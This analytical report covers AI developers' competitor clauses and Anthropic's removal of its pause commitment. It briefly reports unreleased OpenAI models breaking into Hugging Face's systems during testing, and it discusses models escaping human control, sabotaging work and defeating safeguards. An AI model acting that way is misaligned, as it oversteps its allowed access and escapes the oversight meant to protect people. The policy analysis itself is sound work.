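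### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and put it into its search engine the same day. The model did very well on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, three years after Google had done the same over ChatGPT. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) describes the memo using a report by The Information, a technology news site. Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and said OpenAI would delay other projects, including advertising. He also said the company would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

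A few days after the memo, The Verge (2025) reported that OpenAI had moved its target date for releasing the new model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to 9 December because of the competition. The Verge warned that the date might slip, since OpenAI often changed its plans in response to development problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

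At the launch of GPT-5.2, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model was not a direct response to Gemini 3. She said the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She also said OpenAI had been building the model "for many months", according to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025). Other executives said that selected customers, including Shopify and Zoom, had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn concluded that OpenAI must have completed the model before the code red.

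Simo's evidence shows that OpenAI did not create GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, since nobody could build such a model in three weeks, but OpenAI may still have changed the launch date in response. A company can spend many months on a model, plan to release it just before Christmas and then bring the launch forward by ten days when a rival does well. Simo denied that the code red was why GPT-5.2 launched that week, but Altman's code red memo was a reaction to Gemini 3, which had come out 13 days earlier. OpenAI could have moved the date in late November, before he wrote the memo.

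The only direct evidence that the launch date changed is The Verge's report, based on unnamed sources, that a later date had been planned. That report is more specific than Simo's denial, though, and it is consistent with *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, which says some employees asked for a postponement. OpenAI also had a legal reason to play down Google's influence. The Raine lawsuit already alleged that Altman had rushed GPT-4o to beat Google, and another lawsuit over a death came on the day of the launch.

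Gemini 3 probably led OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 about one or two weeks earlier. There is no comparable evidence that it affected the safety tests. The employees who asked for a postponement reportedly wanted time to improve the model, probably its performance, though possibly its safety. Simo said that OpenAI releases a model only when it is "confident that the safety protocols have been followed", and nobody has reported that OpenAI dropped or shortened a test for GPT-5.2. After the complaints in April, OpenAI could have made her assurance more convincing by saying how many days its testers had.

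If the tests were complete, the earlier date did the public little harm. Gemini 3 was already on sale, and by OpenAI's figures GPT-5.2 was safer than the company's earlier models in conversations about self-harm and emotional dependence, so some users may have benefited from getting it sooner. But OpenAI did not have to hurry. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, compared with Gemini's 650 million monthly users, and few ChatGPT users would have left if the launch had come ten days later. The stronger pressure may have come from investors, since OpenAI was spending heavily and hoped to raise another $100 billion.

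## Policy clauses that allow weaker safeguards when a rival's are weaker

A competitor clause is a passage in a safety framework that ties a developer's safeguards to what rivals do. OpenAI added one to its framework on 15 April 2025, days after the report that it had shortened its tests. A company with such a clause states in advance that a rival's conduct may justify weaker protection, whereas a company that blames a rival for a hurried launch is usually explaining a decision it has already made.

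### A baseline that rivals can move

These clauses rely on marginal risk, which is measured against a baseline the company chooses. Companies often prefer it to absolute (total) risk because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability well. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model.

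If a developer judges its model's risk against competitors' models instead of a baseline fixed at an earlier date, the baseline rises whenever a rival releases a more dangerous model. That release can move the developer's own model from unacceptable to acceptable without making it any safer.

Other industries use marginal risk differently. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They grant that biosecurity is a closer parallel, since one more laboratory adds little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated.

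### The wording of the clauses

Under Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, the company might loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government. The policy's example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, in a case where AI would help to stop it. The argument was that the world might need Anthropic's AI for defence, even if Anthropic's safeguards were still useful.

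In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this passage with a much wider one, which it kept in its May 2025 revision. Under the new passage, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It dropped the requirement to consult the authorities first. In exchange, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the American government to regulate.

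OpenAI set more conditions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards in that field only if it

- judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm",
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
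- stays "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the new version, listed the clause among its "targeted improvements".

Under the same framework, rivals can also influence OpenAI's safeguards less visibly. Before an ordinary launch, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. Among other factors, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it assesses by reviewing rivals' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI does not require rigorous confirmation or a public announcement at this stage, so it could give some weight to a rival's weak safeguards without invoking the clause.

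Google DeepMind went furthest in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September, but the new version still lets it lower security for a model whose capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This narrower passage is easier to defend, because a thief gains little by stealing a model's weights if an equally capable model is free to download.

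Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks that same February, with looser wording. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models. Amazon considers whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other companies' models. Meta classes a model as critical only if a catastrophe the company has identified "would not occur without this particular model".

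At these three companies, rivals' models can affect whether a new model counts as dangerous. At OpenAI, by contrast, a rival's launch cannot change whether a model counts as High in biology, because OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021. Read literally, Meta's test would count neither model as critical if two companies each had one that would enable the same attack, because the attack could still happen using the other model. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

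### What a company would have to prove

Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave detailed reasons. Both argued, in effect, that strict safeguards achieve little once an equally dangerous model is available without them. According to the brief, a company that makes this argument has to establish how capable the rival is, how weak the rival's safeguards are, and how relaxing its own would affect total risk. None of the frameworks explains how to do this.

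A company that overestimates its rival's capability will lower its own safeguards for no reason. Such mistakes are likely, because developers struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic had this difficulty with Claude Opus 4. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during testing, unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

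Judging a rival's model from its published results is harder still, since the rival may have exaggerated them or used different tests. Companies can test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but that requires the rival's cooperation or a model that is already public.

Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and an outsider who questions a model sees only some of its safeguards. Two companies may also achieve the same protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues say companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure their own safeguards, let alone anyone else's. They also warn that a company may overrate its own protections and underrate its competitors', especially under commercial pressure. OpenAI would have to make this comparison to keep its promise to stay more protective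 than the rival.

A company that got both judgements right would still have to show that total risk would not rise. For deliberate misuse, the brief gives three conditions for this: attackers know about the rival's model, they can easily switch to it, and they gain nothing by using the two models together. It describes the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

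The first condition can make a large difference. Suppose ten groups a year want help with a biological weapon, and each has a 1 per cent chance of success with an unguarded model and none without. If all ten know about the rival's unguarded model, the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year whatever the careful company does. If only four know about it, the expected number is 0.04, and it rises to 0.1 if the careful company is better known, so that all ten know about its model, and drops its own safeguards.

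A rival's carelessness is an even weaker excuse when the danger is that a model escapes human control. When each unguarded model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of two escapes is 1.99 per cent, if the risks are independent. Williams and colleagues point out that escaped models might also amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code, so two could do more than twice as much harm as one.

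### When harm grows with the number of users

Some harms come from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice or encouragement to a suicidal person. In a hypothetical case, company A's chatbot has 10 million users and no safeguard against dangerous advice. Company B has an equally capable chatbot, 40 million different users, and a safeguard that prevents nine in ten cases of harm. Without a safeguard, one user in 100,000 is seriously harmed each year.

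| What B does | Harmed users of A | Harmed users of B | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its safeguard | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Weakens it to prevent one case in ten | 100 | 360 | 460 |
| Drops it | 100 | 400 | 500 |

If B drops its safeguard, its chatbot is still no more dangerous to each user than A's, so its marginal risk per user, measured against A's model, is zero. But the total harm more than triples, because A's carelessness had not affected B's users, and they lose the safeguard that was protecting them.

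In the middle row, Company B keeps a promise like OpenAI's by staying more protective than A, yet the total still more than triples. A promise to stay ahead of the worst rival therefore gives little protection by itself. The real protection in OpenAI's clause is the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI judges whether that condition is met.

This example is a weaker objection to OpenAI's clause than to the general idea, because OpenAI limits its framework to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Bad advice to individuals mostly falls outside it. Cyberattacks are within its scope, however, and the damage from some of them also adds up across many users. A terrorist group with one plan needs only one unguarded model, but thousands of criminals may each use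 whichever model they already have.

### Sudden and gradual erosion

Competitor clauses could lower standards even if every company assessed its rivals correctly. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden race to the bottom, in which several companies drop a safeguard as soon as one does. The least responsible company then sets the standard for the industry. Anthropic's clause did not require it to stay more protective than that company. OpenAI promised to do so, but its safeguards could still end up only slightly stronger.

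A defender of these clauses might argue that they discourage rivals from weakening their safeguards, because a company can expect less advantage from doing so if it knows others will follow. This can work between companies that compete for the same customers and fear a common disaster. It is unlikely to deter a developer that gives its model away or thinks the dangers are imaginary. Relaxing safeguards in retaliation also mainly hurts the public, unlike a trade sanction.

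Safeguards can erode gradually even if no company deliberately abandons them. Suppose ten companies in turn each accept 5 per cent more risk than the level they find. The total ends up 63 per cent higher, although no company approved an increase of more than 5 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of such "risk creep". A fixed baseline would expose it, because the tenth company would have to compare its model with the world as it was before the first increase.

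Companies that use a competitor clause may also face lawsuits. A company that recognises a danger, installs a safeguard and later weakens it cannot easily argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. It also cannot always avoid liability by arguing that its competitors would have caused the same harm. Williams and colleagues compare its position with that of five asbestos mine owners who all failed to protect the same worker, when exposure at any two mines was enough to cause his cancer. Each owner could truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. Whether courts would treat AI developers this way is uncertain, and the brief does not offer a full legal analysis.

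### The case for a narrow clause

The companies' best argument for these clauses concerns open-weight models. If an equally capable model is free to download, anyone can test what it can do, and users can often remove its safeguards, so the rival is much easier to judge. A company that keeps refusing the same requests may then inconvenience honest researchers while hardly slowing attackers. It may also be spending money and staff time that would prevent more harm elsewhere.

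This is a good argument for relaxing a particular misuse safeguard when the free model is just as capable in the relevant field. Even then, some attackers will lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves and will find a polished commercial product easier to use. Williams and colleagues say switching from a closed model to an open one may be relatively costly.

The argument doesn't extend to safeguards against a developer's own model misbehaving. In August 2026 OpenAI described new monitoring for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards during training and evaluation. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring needs computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the amount being monitored. A company under pressure would be glad to save that much, but a rival's failure to monitor its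 models does not make OpenAI's models any less likely to break into someone else's systems.

The companies may care more about cost than they acknowledge in their policies. None of the frameworks reviewed here explicitly cites competitive disadvantage as a reason to lower safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI instead argue that the safeguards would achieve little. A company that weakens an effective safeguard because it is expensive should have to say so, because the public might prefer to keep it.

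### OpenAI's rewriting and the clauses' later fate

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level in Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, after pausing some work on Astra, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the competitor clause was added later.

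The announcement dealt with monitoring, alignment and security. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring these safeguards together, and did not mention the competitor clause. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework, so the update OpenAI had expected to make beforehand was late. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, so as far as the public can tell, the clause is still in force.

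It is also unclear who at OpenAI would "rigorously confirm" the facts about a rival. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, may limit what the company could do with the clause. It explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, and OpenAI has designated it as the framework it must comply with under California's Senate Bill 53. Because this framework contains no competitor clause, invoking the clause in the other document would not lift the framework's ban on deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels".

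Those limits still leave OpenAI a good deal of discretion. It decides which levels are acceptable, and its risk analysis may draw on "insights from other deployed models". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is not much clearer. It seems to let companies consider open models when deciding how securely to guard their own, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may do the same for other safety measures.

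No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI promised to announce any such use, and its statements about Astra in August 2026 describe stronger safeguards. But the lack of announcements is only modest evidence that rivals have had no influence. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did not promise announcements in their passages on competitors, and OpenAI can take rivals into account in its ordinary reviews. Because these policies are voluntary, a company can also rewrite its policy instead of using the exception in it, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

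## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training or releasing its models if it could not make them safe enough, and gave competition as the main reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". TIME reported that the company's leaders had for years cited this promise as evidence that they would withstand market pressure to rush out a dangerous technology.

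Under the old policy, if a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and would pause if they were not ready. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

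### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
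| Helping expert teams to make new and worse weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses | The same argument, to a standard that holds against well-funded attackers |
| Opportunities for an AI system to sabotage important work | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings | A strong argument that states, insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

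Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". Its own commitments become weaker as the danger rises. It expects to meet the industry standard continuously for known weapons. For automated research, which it thinks could make all the other threats develop very quickly, it broadly expects to lead the industry but does not guarantee how safe models with this capability will be.

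The new policy also requires two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments but publicly grades itself on. One goal was to build an internal method that would match the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to find ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. Non-binding goals can evidently lead to results, although Anthropic both chose this goal and judged whether it was met.

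Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high, and goes ahead partly because other developers' models would pose risks anyway, it must compare those models and their safeguards with its own. If that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company.

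These conditions are stricter than those in the competitor clause that Anthropic adopted in 2024, but the policy now starts from weaker safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy began with strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals adopt them or fall well behind. Anthropic therefore no longer needs evidence about its rivals to justify weaker safeguards, but it does need such evidence before it has to strengthen them.

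### Anthropic's reasons

The policy's argument about competitors has four steps.

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all developers do.
2. If one developer pauses to work on safeguards while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace.
3. The developer that paused falls behind and can no longer do useful safety research or influence policy.
4. The world may then be less safe than if nobody had paused, so a promise to pause makes sense only if rivals make it too.

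Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He added that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The first step is true but proves little, because a developer's own models are part of the total. The next two depend on how long the pause lasts and how careless the rivals are. A company with a three-month lead is still ahead after a six-week pause. If its rivals' safeguards are as good as its own, the company loses business by falling behind, but the world need not become less safe.

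Even if all four steps hold, they justify only an exception for when careless rivals are close, and the old policy already had one. Williams and Freund reply that using this exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. But Anthropic can still make that argument in a Risk Report. The protection against abuse comes from the new disclosure and approval duties, which Anthropic could have added to the old exception.

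Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post that announced the change, including that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

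Anthropic also wrote that the American government had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety, and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards required at later thresholds. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Impossibility alone is a poor reason to drop the pause commitment, because Anthropic had made it for cases in which the safeguards were not ready. It becomes a reason only if the pause would be very long and rivals would continue in the meantime, so Anthropic's case depends mostly on the argument about competitors.

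A better independent reason is that the old rules gave Anthropic a motive to underrate its own models, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A company with no competitors would have the same motive. But Anthropic could also have addressed this problem by letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

### When Anthropic must still delay

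Appendix A of the new policy contains what remains of the duty to pause. It describes three scenarios, each of which depends on competitors.

| Scenario | What Anthropic has to know | What it must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
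| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

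Anthropic decides whether a scenario applies. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell and "will have to use our best judgment". A rival's safeguards are hard to assess from outside, as the previous section described. A company that can't assess them has to keep its own safeguards under a competitor clause, but has no duty to delay under Appendix A.

The requirement that every close competitor be careful is especially hard to meet. Suppose four rivals are about to build highly capable models, and Anthropic is 90 per cent sure that each rival's safety case is sound. If its doubts about them are independent, it can be only about 66 per cent sure that all four are sound, which is hardly strong evidence.

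The most important gap is that neither duty to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, even if most competitors have excellent safeguards. One duty requires Anthropic to have a clear lead, and the other requires all its competitors to be careful. The duty that depends on a lead also ends when a rival catches up. If Anthropic were three months ahead and needed five months to contain the risk, that duty would lapse before the risk was contained.

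Appendix A also does not require any delay for a model below the "highly capable" level, which concerns automating research. A model that could help someone make a known biological weapon might fall below that level. Anthropic has separately committed to keep ASL-3 protections for such models, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet that commitment.

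The duty to match careful competitors is a promise to cooperate in the Stag Hunt from the opening section's payoff tables, by taking care if everyone else does. The promise could help, because it gives a rival that wants Anthropic to slow down a reason to demonstrate its own safety publicly. Anthropic wrote that such commitments might help to avoid an inadvertent race to the bottom. But a single careless developer can release Anthropic from the promise.

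On 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other cases too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no scenario applies. This corrects a possible misreading that Anthropic intended to continue except in the scenarios in Appendix A. It adds no duty to pause, which the company was already free to do. Anthropic used that freedom on 30 November, when it announced that it would hold back a new model for six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

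### An early test of Appendix A

Anthropic has revised its definition of "highly capable" since February. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and further acceleration seems likely. In its example, a normal year of progress multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, and a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81.

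The July revision also specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. The exclusion fits that aim, but it also means that AI could be doing much of the research at Anthropic without Appendix A applying.

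On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic wrote that it had met the most serious threshold in its policy, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noted that the company was still "evaluating the implications". Anthropic does not appear to have announced by early December whether Appendix A now requires anything of it. It would be required to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one is careful.

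Outsiders have had some chance to check the part of this decision that concerns Anthropic's own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

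METR could disagree with Anthropic in public because it had seen confidential data. No reviewer has comparable access to all of Anthropic's competitors, so nobody can check the part of the decision that depends on them as thoroughly. Competition also limited what METR could publish. Anthropic withheld forecasts about future models, among other things, and said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason for secrecy, but without those forecasts the public cannot judge a decision that rests on them.

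### A response to something that had not happened

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because of what it expected rivals to do. The policy does not name a competitor whose conduct made the change necessary. After describing the danger of pausing alone, version 3.0 adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, contains the same words.

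Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" sounds more like a description of the present. The two accounts are compatible. Rivals were certainly advancing quickly, but the feared situation also required one developer to pause while others continued without strong protections. No leading developer had paused in this way, so the situation could not have arisen yet, however careless the others were. The sentence in the policy is therefore an honest admission about timing, but it gives little information about how rivals were behaving.

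Anthropic's own account of its competitors' behaviour is fairly encouraging. In its February post, it credited the old policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, and said that some companies had introduced filters like its own against biological weapons. It also reported that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, which the pause commitment had so far required, on its own and "at reasonable costs".

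There were also grounds for pessimism. By 2025, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added provisions about competitors to their frameworks, so Anthropic could not assume that they would keep their safeguards if a rival did not. Anthropic also expected the safeguards above ASL-3 to be far more burdensome, and wanted to change the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

One argument for changing the commitment early is that a company looks worse if it rewrites a rule on the day the rule would first constrain it, and outsiders then have less time to object. But Anthropic also gave up the commitment before finding out whether its forecast was right. It could have kept the commitment, published the conditions under which it would abandon it, and waited. The wait might have been short, since METR thinks the models may have crossed the research threshold less than five months after the change.

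Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place but had weakened its commitments for the future. A security standard meant to stop states from stealing model weights, presented as a commitment in the old policy, became a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also dropped a promise that, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, it would develop a case explaining how it had reduced risks to acceptable levels. The public has lost protection only if Anthropic goes ahead in a case where it would have stopped under the old policy, and nobody outside the company can yet identify such a case.

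### The dispute over broken promises

Some critics were less upset by the new policy than by what Anthropic's employees had told them about the old one. One recalled staff saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company "to a mast", like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Others wrote that people had chosen careers relying on the promise. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop its commitment to pause.

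Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, conceded that it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was committing itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for this. He denied that changing the policy fundamentally was a betrayal, because he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. His earlier writing had presented pause commitments mainly as a route to regulation, and had suggested "escape clauses" for cases where a less careful developer was close to building a more capable model. One critic accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent, but said that other employees had described the policy quite differently.

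Another Anthropic researcher had defended the old policy by pointing out that it stated clearly when the company would pause. He now replied that he had described the text accurately and had not claimed it would never change. But his critics thought that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not really committed itself.

Karnofsky also said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it. This is a fair objection to claims based on remembered conversations. It is weaker against claims based on the written policy, which used the words "public commitment", or on TIME's account that Anthropic's leaders cited the promise as proof of their responsibility.

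The 2024 competitor clause is only a partial defence. Anyone who had read it knew that the promise had a limit. But Anthropic did not announce that the clause's condition, a careless rival at or near a threshold, had been met, and in the new policy it described a closely related danger as not yet having arisen. It changed the promise through its ordinary power to amend the policy. It was entitled to do that, but a reader who had studied the clause would still have been surprised.

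### Verdicts on the exchange

Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, wrote that their initial reaction was "rather negative" but became more positive as they studied the details. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also regretted losing a signal to governments, which might take the danger seriously if a leading company halted its work and lost money by doing so. A Risk Report justifying a release despite unacceptable danger would, they thought, attract much less attention. They feared that other companies would cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own commitments without being as transparent.

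Williams and Freund accepted the change mainly because they thought the Roadmap and the Risk Reports made Anthropic more transparent. Losing the promise worried them less, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause and partly because the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why, and they considered the last option the most honest. Anthropic could also have made a smaller promise that it could realistically keep, such as a delay of up to three months for any model that failed its safety standard. The six-week delay in November suggests that this would not have been ruinous. Williams and Freund suggest other modest commitments that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on safety goals and board approval for releasing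 models above a certain level of capability.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that the change was understandable but reflected badly on the world's readiness for dangerous AI. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Anthropic's experience with biology shows that it was already hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the old thresholds might not have set off an alarm either. But a company that is unsure whether it has crossed a fixed threshold has to discuss the question, and until the change Anthropic had responded to such doubts by adding safeguards.

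The argument was still going in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, included version 3.0 in a list of Anthropic's failings. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict biological filters and the delay of an earlier model, Mythos. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, accepted that these costs were substantial but judged that a company could be both "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

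Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue. It also weakens the case for dropping the pause commitment, because the company did each thing on the list without waiting for its rivals to do the same. His defenders can answer that a few costly choices are very different from an open-ended pause, which might last years. That is a reason to limit how long a company promises to wait, but Anthropic's policy now sets no minimum wait.

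If the problem is one of collective action, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds everyone. Williams and Freund argued in the spring that Anthropic was doing less to obtain such a rule than its own reasoning called for. In November, Amodei published an outline for American legislation that included limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. Such a law would remove much of the reason for abandoning the pause commitment, at least with respect to American competitors.

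## Anthropic's argument that a careful developer must stay at the frontier

One of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment in February 2026 was that a developer that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research or influence policy. The company has made some version of this argument since its early years, but it has changed its view of how competitive it needs to be. In 2022 and 2023 it wanted models close to the best available. By 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that Anthropic's strategy works much better for a company in the lead.

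### From near the front to the front

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022, about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It used the model for safety research and did not release it. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun to deploy Claude only after other companies' public models had come closer to matching it, by which time launching it would add less to the race.

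Anthropic also gave safety reasons for building large models. It argued that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to produce convincing evidence of the danger, which Anthropic expected would also require large models. The company admitted that this created "a difficult trade-off". It did not want safety research to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also did not want the most careful researchers to work only on systems "far behind the frontier".

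These reasons support staying within reach of the frontier, but not necessarily leading it. According to a comment in the online discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an Anthropic employee said in 2023 that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, where it would accelerate the race.

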